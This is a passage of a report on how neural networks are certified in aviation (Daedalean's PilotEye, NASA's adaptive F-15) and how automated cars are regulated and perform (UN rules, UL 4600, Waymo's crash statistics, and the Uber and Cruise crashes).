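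By June 2025, regulators from both authorities had made several week-long visits to Daedalean's offices and completed two of the four audits. AOPA's *Daedalean PilotEye*, published in October 2025, still listed two as complete, with the third beginning that summer. These audits usually cover, in order, the plans, the development work, the verification results and the final package. Completing two didn't necessarily put the company halfway through the process, because the third is where auditors would normally examine whether the tests are sufficient, and the old standard provides no way to judge that for a network.

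Neither company has given a specific reason for the slipped dates. Avidyne blamed its suppliers for a delay in 2022, but that delay affected a different product, the software for its navigation units. Bas Gouverneur, then Daedalean's chief executive, told AOPA that nobody had tried the new concepts in practice before this project, that there was no code for regulators to check line by line, and that the two authorities were watching each other's progress to stay aligned. Any of these could have slowed the work, but he did not give them as reasons for missing a particular date.

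The drone developer Destinus agreed in August 2025 to buy Daedalean, and AIN's *Drone Developer Destinus Buys Artificial Intelligence Pioneer Daedalean* (2025) reported that the buyer would give priority to advanced uncrewed aircraft. Destinus completed the purchase in January 2026 for 180 million Swiss francs, about $225 million (Destinus, 2026). It promised to continue civil work, including pilot assistance, but most of the uses it listed were military, such as guidance for interceptors and cruise missiles. Gouverneur became its chief military programme officer. Destinus's announcement did not mention PilotEye, so the project may be continuing slowly or may have stopped.

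### Announcements that are not approvals

The Destinus announcement also described Daedalean's technology as "certified". No known certificate supports this, and three months earlier AOPA had written that no safety-critical AI technology had been certified for civil aviation. An earlier headline in Future Transport-News' *Latest Daedalean News* made a similar claim, calling the helicopter operator Helisul the first in the world to "roll out" an AI-enhanced fleet, but the text below it said only that Helisul had selected PilotEye.

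Forecasts of regulatory approval have slipped too. Bezzecchi and colleagues, writing in 2025, expected EASA's first formal approvals by the end of that year. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, thought EASA might approve two systems within 12 months, first a runway overrun alerting system, which warns pilots when the aircraft is unlikely to stop before the end of the runway, and then traffic detection.

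In July 2026 EASA did certify a runway overrun system, for Embraer's E2 family of jets, but it does not appear to be the first approved neural network in an airliner. MD80.it's *Gli Embraer E2 jets ottengono la certificazione EASA* (2026) reproduces a company statement that describes an energy-based system using Embraer's own algorithms, with no mention of machine learning. Another manufacturer might use a network to estimate the braking, but the system can work without one. An aircraft that touches down at 70 metres per second and slows by 2 metres per second every second needs 70² ÷ (2 × 2) = 1,225 metres to stop, and the software can compare that with the runway left.

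When Ryan reported on EASA's AI conference in September 2026, the cockpit systems on show were demonstrations. One of them, from the Spanish company Kairós Aeroespacial, helps crews compare their options and leaves the decision to the pilot. Joby Aviation, which is developing air taxis, uses machine learning for three functions in its automated flight system: navigating without GPS, detecting obstacles and recognising terrain. Joby has also demonstrated an aircraft stopping by itself for an unexpected object on a taxiway.

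The FAA can also permit a drone operator to fly under stated conditions, such as on a particular route, without finding that the drone's software meets any assurance level. In 2019 it allowed the Kansas Department of Transportation to fly a drone beyond its pilot's sight with no observers on the ground, using Iris Automation's camera system to watch for aircraft. The FAA can grant such permissions because the drone is small and the airspace quiet.

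### The F-15 that learned in flight

NASA had put a neural network in a far more critical role two decades earlier. Its Intelligent Flight Control System project used a heavily modified F-15 to test whether a network could help a pilot keep control of a damaged aircraft. In 1998, the US Air Force and Boeing had flown an adaptive network with a similar purpose on the X-36, a small, tailless, remotely piloted jet.

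Most modern fighters have a computer that uses a model of how the aircraft responds to turn the pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. Suppose that, in the model, moving the tail surfaces by 1 degree changes the pitch rate by 2 degrees per second every second. (The numbers are invented, and the real controller was much more complicated.) If the pilot asks for a change of 4, the computer moves the surfaces by 2 degrees. But if one surface has jammed and the others have only half the effect, the change is 2 instead of 4. The network uses this difference to increase the command gradually until the surfaces are moving by 4 degrees and the aircraft does what the pilot asked.

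In the mid-2000s, NASA engineers simulated a failure in flight by locking one of the F-15's tail surfaces in place. Pilots flew the F-15 in formation with another aircraft, both with its network on and with it off. The F-15 generally responded better in pitch with the network on, but it tended towards pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's corrections arrive out of step with the aircraft's movements and make them worse. This is a known danger with any controller that adapts while a person is also adapting.

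NASA approved the flights itself, as it does for its research aircraft, and never sought a civil certificate. The flights stayed within a limited range of speeds and altitudes, and the pilot could switch back to the conventional controls. Switching back would not protect airline passengers if the conventional controls had failed.

A network like this could not be certified today because it keeps learning in service, so its weights at the end of a flight differ from those engineers tested before take-off. Engineers would have to show that every set of weights the network could learn is safe, including those it would reach after a failure that nobody had tested.

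### Comparing the cases

| | Collins cruise level | PilotEye | NASA F-15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the network does | Suggests an altitude | Points out other aircraft | Corrects the flight controls |
| Assurance level | D | C intended | None (research aircraft) |
| Conventional answer to check against | An existing algorithm | None | A model of the undamaged aircraft |
| Pilot's part | Accepts or ignores the suggestion | Looks out, and decides what to do | Flies, and can switch the network off |
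| Learns in service | No | No | Yes |
| Time taken | Over a year to agree on the evidence | Nearly five years since the application | Several years of research |
| Result | Approved means of compliance | No known certificate | Flight data |

Collins's network, which got furthest with a regulator, had the lowest assurance level, an algorithm to check against, and a pilot who could ignore it with little consequence. A pilot alone isn't enough, since PilotEye has one too. The other differences between the two projects also favored Collins. Its network was smaller, took numbers instead of images, came from a large company with long experience of certification, and needed only an agreement on evidence, while Daedalean needed a finished product. One success and one unfinished attempt can't show which of these differences mattered. Under the rule that Littlewood and Strigini used, an observer who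 began with no opinion and counted PilotEye as a failure would give the next project a chance of success of (1 + 1) ÷ (2 + 2), or one half, the same as before either project.

The public record is also a biased sample. Authorities don't normally publish issue papers and review items, and most companies that have received them for neural networks have said nothing about the results. A company can withdraw quietly after a discouraging response, so the lack of announced rejections doesn't mean the authorities have been lenient. Suppliers may also have received approvals that they saw no reason to advertise.

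None of these cases provides evidence about safety in service, because no civil fleet is known to fly with one of these networks. Even a successful cruise-level function would provide little, since a poor suggestion wastes fuel but rarely endangers anyone. PilotEye's remaining audits would be more informative. If PilotEye passed, the auditors' findings would show what they accept in place of low-level requirements for a network that reads images. If it failed, their reasons would show which part of learning assurance falls short.

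## How automated cars are approved, and their safety record

Driverless taxis rely on neural networks for safety on every trip, while no civil aircraft fleet is known to do so. A robotaxi's cameras, radars and laser scanners feed networks that detect pedestrians, cyclists and other cars, and nobody is at the wheel to brake if the networks miss someone. Private robotaxi fleets in the United States and China more than doubled in 2025, to 8,000 vehicles, according to International Energy Agency figures in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

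An airliner can manage without neural networks because transponders and air traffic control provide the positions of other aircraft. An automated car can't locate pedestrians this way, since they don't carry transponders. However, a car has an easier fallback because it can usually stop.

The two industries also have very different safety records. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a US road death rate for 2022 of about 1.34 per 100 million miles driven. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is one death in about 2.5 million hours of driving, or 400 times the rate that aviation permits for a single catastrophic failure condition. Regulators therefore give up little safety by keeping networks out of airliners, whereas keeping them out of cars leaves the death rate of human drivers in place.

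### American self-certification

In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards for equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) says it has studied how 81 of these standards could apply to automated vehicles. None of the standards tests whether software can drive, and Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that no federal safety rule for automated driving is in force. A company therefore needs no federal approval to add a driving system to a car that otherwise meets the standards.

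Federal oversight comes afterwards. Since 2021, a Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving. If NHTSA's investigators find a software defect, the recall is usually an update sent to every car. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations, the agency began collecting comments in July 2026 for new voluntary guidance that may include chapters on safety cases and safety management. The comment period runs until July 2027.

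U.S. states decide who may operate automated cars. California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial use, and a second agency licenses companies to carry passengers. Arizona has asked for much less, mainly a written statement that the vehicle meets certain conditions. A state can suspend a permit the same day, which is faster than a federal recall.

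### Type approval under Regulations 157 and 171

European type approval of automated driving follows regulations that the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) administers. Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping on motorways, at first only up to 60 km/h. While active, the system drives the car in place of the driver and must be able to stop it if the driver doesn't take over when asked, according to the copy of the regulation hosted by MarkLines.

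The regulation specifies behaviour that a test track can check. If a slower car cuts in, the system must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision exceeds:

(speed difference ÷ (2 × 6)) + 0.35 seconds

In the formula, 6 is a braking rate in metres per second squared, and 0.35 allows for a delay before braking. With a speed difference of 10 metres per second, the limit is 1.18 seconds, so the system must avoid hitting a car that cuts in 12 metres ahead if that car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. A tester can measure all of this without knowing whether a neural network or hand-written code detected the other car.

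Regulation 171 covers driver control assistance systems, which steer and control speed while the driver keeps watching the road and remains responsible. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) describes its provisions as technologically neutral. An authority audits the manufacturer's documents, runs tests on a track and on public roads, and receives reports from cars in use. The wording of each requirement depends on how well it can be verified. "The system shall" is used for behaviour expected in every relevant test, and "the system shall aim to" for behaviour that circumstances may prevent. "Shall be designed to" is used for behaviour that an assessor can judge better from the design than from a test.

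That third group is awkward for a neural network because an assessor can read a hand-written control strategy, but would have to judge a learned one largely from evidence about its training and tests.

### The UN regulation on automated driving systems

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted the first global rules for cars that do all the driving. The Korea Herald reports that countries voted twice on identical requirements, once under each of two treaties. Under the 1958 agreement, which includes the EU, Japan and Britain, an approval in one country is valid in the others. The United States, China and Canada belong to the 1998 agreement, under which each country decides whether to put the rules into its own law.

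The version for type approval, draft Regulation 185, was not yet in force in October 2026. Under a United Nations (2026) notice issued on 30 July, it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object within six months. In an AFP report carried by The Korea Herald, an official of the forum said he expected it to take effect in January 2027.

Manufacturers will have to:

- run an audited safety management system for the whole life of the driving system;
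- submit a safety case for the system;
- show that their simulators and other test tools are credible;
- record safety-relevant data in the car, monitor its performance in service, and report it.

WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) adds that the system must drive at least as well as a competent human. The regulation doesn't define this standard numerically. Draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* leaves manufacturers to explain how they apply the concept of a "competent and careful" driver, and doesn't presume that any one approach is best. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that Japan's co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail tests.

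Because of this flexibility, two authorities could reach different conclusions about similar evidence, and every country in the 1958 agreement would have to accept the more lenient one. The motoring federation FIA, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, welcomed the rules but called them the beginning of a regulatory framework, not a definitive validation of the technology.

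None of these routes requires anyone to examine the trained network in the way EASA's learning assurance does. In 2023 the carmakers' associations argued that existing UN vehicle rules still worked for machine learning as it was then used (GlobalAutoRegs, *Industry Position on usage of AI Machine Learning*, 2023). The forum had already taken the view that a new version of approved AI software needs approval again (GlobalAutoRegs, *Views on Artificial Intelligence*, 2022). France's representative was concerned about transparency and about being able to check that such systems work properly. A UN working group is now writing a reference document on AI in vehicles, due in June 2027.

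### UL 4600 and Waymo's safety case

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, sets out what the safety case for a driverless vehicle should cover. A safety case has claims, arguments that support them, and evidence for the arguments. A claim might be that the car will not hit a pedestrian in low sun. The argument could be that the car either detects the pedestrian or detects that glare has blinded its camera and slows down. The evidence would include the roughly 3,000 test crossings needed to show that the car overlooks fewer than one pedestrian in 1,000.

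UL 4600 lists many topics that the developer must either address or justify leaving out, including training data, maintenance and the behaviour of passengers. An independent assessor then checks the case. The standard also requires safety performance indicators, measurements that would show a claim to be false. For the claim about low sun, the developer could count late detections in service and reopen the argument if they exceeded one in 1,000. The standard doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, and American companies follow it voluntarily.

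*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò et al., 2023) describes how Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, argues that its cars are safe. The goal is the absence of unreasonable risk. Waymo divides the hazards into those that come from the vehicle's architecture, from its driving behaviour, and from running the service, such as a passenger leaving a door open. It predicts the remaining risk before a release, then compares the prediction with what happens on the road. A separate review checks whether the evidence is trustworthy and whether the arguments support the goal.

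One test of behaviour compares the car with a model of a driver who is sober and already looking at the danger. Waymo's researchers simulated 16 collisions based on fatal crashes in Arizona, with the model driver and Waymo's software each taking the place of the driver who had to react to somebody else's mistake. The model driver avoided 62.5% of the collisions and the software avoided 75%. The model driver is much harder to match than an average driver, but avoiding 12 collisions rather than 10 is a small difference, and Waymo's staff built both the model and the simulation. The company has published many supporting studies but not the complete safety case.

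### The 275-million-mile sum

Kalra and Paddock (2016) of the RAND Corporation, in *Driving to Safety*, asked how far a fleet must drive to show that it is no deadlier than people. Their benchmark was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and the calculation has the same form as the three-billion-hour one for aircraft software. If the fleet has no fatal crash, it needs n miles, where:

(1 − 0.0000000109)^n = 0.05, which gives n ≈ 275 million

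A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover the required distance of about 275 million miles. At the 2022 rate of 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles, that distance falls to about 224 million miles.

Estimating a fleet's death rate takes more driving than showing that the fleet is no worse than human drivers. To estimate the rate to within 20% with 95% confidence, a developer needs data on about (1.96 ÷ 0.2)² = 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human death rate.

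Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't prove their cars safe by test driving before putting them on sale, and this is still true of a new entrant. Waymo has now driven about the required distance, with 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026 by its own count. It had 170.7 million at the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), so at this pace driving 275 million miles takes under a year and a half.

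Two people died in crashes involving Waymos during those miles, however. In January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco that included an empty Waymo, killing someone in another car. That September, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, hit the back of a Waymo, was struck by a second vehicle, and died. Neither crash suggests bad driving by the Waymo, but the human death rate also includes crashes in which the driver was blameless, so both deaths count in the comparison. With two deaths, the calculation requires about 578 million miles.

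The mileage total also combines many versions of the software. As with aircraft programs, a strict tester would restart the count after each update, and a fleet that updates every few weeks would never accumulate enough miles. In practice everyone pools the miles, which assumes that each new version is at least about as safe as the last. Because the pooled mileage can't support that assumption, release testing has to.

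### Fewer crashes than human drivers

Less severe crashes are common enough to measure much sooner. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had about 58 crashes with serious injuries or deaths over the same distance, while its cars had three. That count could be low by chance, but its upper 95% confidence limit is about nine, which would still be 85% fewer than the human estimate.

| Study | Driverless miles | Compared with | Result for Waymo |
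|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues (Waymo), 2024 | 7.1 million | Police-reported crashes | 80% fewer crashes with injuries |
| Swiss Re and Waymo, 2024 | 25.3 million | Insurance claims | 92% fewer injury claims |
| Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 2026 | About 50 million | Police-reported crashes | 81% fewer crashes with injuries |
| Waymo's website, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Police-reported crashes, adjusted for location | 82% fewer crashes with injuries |

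*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises the first of these studies, and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* summarises the second. Swiss Re, a reinsurer, also found that Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than people driving the newest cars, which have modern safety aids. This partly answers the objection that the average human driver may be in an old car. The average still includes drunk and drowsy drivers, so it is a lower standard than the "competent and careful" driver in the UN rules.

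Waymo's staff wrote the first study and helped with the second, and the website is Waymo's own. Its underlying method has been through peer review, and other researchers can reproduce the results from crash reports that companies must file by law. Several of its choices could still favour the company:

- The human figures include a correction for the 32% of injury crashes that never reach the police. Without it, the advantage on injuries falls from 82% to about 74%.
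- Waymo counts a serious injury only after obtaining the police report. Cases without one go into an "unknown" category, so the figure of three could rise.
- It weights the human figures towards the streets where its cars drive most. In San Francisco this gives a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, against 1.95 in Phoenix. Halving the San Francisco figure would still leave Waymo 80% better there.

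The most useful outside check is IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The institute, which insurers fund, removed hundreds of duplicates from the federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged that an ordinary person would have reported only 22% of the remaining 736 crashes to the police. Of those reportable crashes, 64 involved a Waymo with no driver, which is 68% fewer per mile than people had in the same cities. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's cars crashed 4% more often than people did, though Collision Repair Mag notes that the researchers had only about 555,000 miles to examine there.

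The comparison is probably biased against Waymo, because people fail to report many crashes that they should. However, it excludes freeways. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts similarly object that the cars travel only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. Waymo's current cities also get little snow.

IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because the law requires companies to report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo publishes its mileage. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether other companies' cars are safer than human drivers. A good safety record also depends on a company's cars, maps, sensors and support staff, so it can't be credited to its neural networks alone or to driverless cars in general.

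### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. Using the car's records, the NTSB found that the sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away. The software then kept switching its classification of her between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle.

Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was moving into the car's path. The designers also had not allowed for pedestrians crossing the road outside a marked crossing. The system detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any reaction, to prevent braking for false alarms. Braking at 7 metres per second squared from that point would have reduced the impact speed from 39 miles an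 hour to about 15.

Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking so that the two systems wouldn't interfere with each other. The human operator was supposed to be the backup, but she was looking at her phone. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause. It also blamed Arizona's weak oversight and Uber's poor risk assessment and failure to supervise operators, which it attributed to the company's inadequate safety culture.

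### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then pulled over towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find out why. Exponent concluded that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car was designed to move out of the road after a side impact. The woman's lower legs were visible on a camera, but the system did not track her. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a crash.

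California suspended Cruise's driverless permits about three weeks after the crash, partly because, it said, the company had misrepresented what happened. A law firm hired by Cruise blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for crash reports that left out that the car had dragged a pedestrian. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

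### Federal investigations of Tesla and Waymo

NHTSA's largest finding on driver assistance came in April 2024, when it closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers' misuse of the system apparently played a part. It described a critical gap between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do, and criticised the system's weak checks on driver attention. Tesla had already recalled two million cars to strengthen those checks. NHTSA opened further investigations of Tesla's more advanced system, Full Self-Driving, in 2024 over crashes in glare, fog and dust, and in 2025 over red-light and wrong-way violations.

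Waymo has had recalls too. In December 2023, two of its cars hit the same badly towed pickup truck in Phoenix within minutes, because both ran the same software, which wrongly predicted how a truck facing backwards would move. In 2025 the company recalled about 3,000 vehicles after some had passed stopped school buses. Austin's school district reported more violations after a software update that Waymo had expected to fix the problem.

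| Case | Probably learned | Designed by people | Organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | The changing label | Discarded positions, the one-second pause, Volvo's braking switched off | One unsupervised operator, weak safety management |
| Cruise | Losing track of the woman | Pulling over after a side impact | Incomplete reports to regulators |
| Tesla Autopilot | Missed hazards in some crashes | Weak checks on the driver's attention | A name that suggested more than the system could do |
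| Waymo and the towed truck | The predicted path | The response to that prediction | No blame reported |

The first column is partly inference, since investigators seldom say which parts of the software were trained. In the Uber and Cruise cases, the network's error led to serious harm because the designed rules did not allow for it. Engineers could have found those rules with conventional safety analysis, without any new method for neural networks, by asking what happens when the network changes an object's label or when the car doesn't know where the person it hit has gone.

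### End-to-end driving

Investigators could establish all this because the software had separate stages for identifying objects, predicting their movements, and planning the car's path. Engineers test the first stage against labelled images and the third by giving it a correct list of objects. They can also give each stage its own requirement and share of the acceptable risk.

An end-to-end system trains one network to turn camera images into a path or a steering command. It may drive better, because the network can use cues that don't fit into a list of objects, such as a pedestrian's hesitation. Tesla moved its city driving to such a network in early 2024 and said it had replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code. Because the system produces no intermediate list of objects, a tester who sees the car swerve can't tell whether it detected an object that wasn't there or reacted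 badly to a real one. Salay and colleagues had advised against this design for that reason before any carmaker sold it.

Some developers train the network as a whole but also have it output a list of the objects it detects. The list helps with debugging, but the planned path doesn't necessarily depend on it. The network could list a pedestrian correctly and still steer as if the pedestrian weren't there.

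Another response is to check the path with conventional software. Researchers at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance technology, published rules for this in 2017 under the name Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The minimum gap behind another car is:

gap = v × t + ½ × a × t² + (v + a × t)² ÷ 2b − u² ÷ 2B

Here v is the car's speed, u the speed of the car in front, t the reaction time, and a the most the car might accelerate during that time. The car behind then brakes at b or harder, while the one in front brakes at no more than B. With both cars at 20 metres per second, a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, and braking rates of 4 and 8 metres per second squared, the gap is about 40 metres. A programmer can write this check from a requirement and test it completely. But the check depends on the other car's position, and if a network supplies that,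 the check can approve a dangerous path when the network is wrong. Radar can measure the distance to a car independently of the network, but it is much less useful for recognising a child about to step off the kerb.

Developers can also test the whole system in simulation. For an end-to-end network, the simulator must generate realistic camera images that change as the network steers. The UN rules require manufacturers to show that their simulation tools are credible. A network that fails to detect real children could pass tests in a simulator that renders children poorly, so developers need to compare simulated images with road data from the relevant conditions.

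Regulators have had less to change, because rules about a car's behaviour apply whether or not an end-to-end neural network drives it. The UN's June 2026 rules have no separate approval route for cars that use one. China's representative told the drafting group that China was preparing its own regulation, based on the UN text but more detailed.
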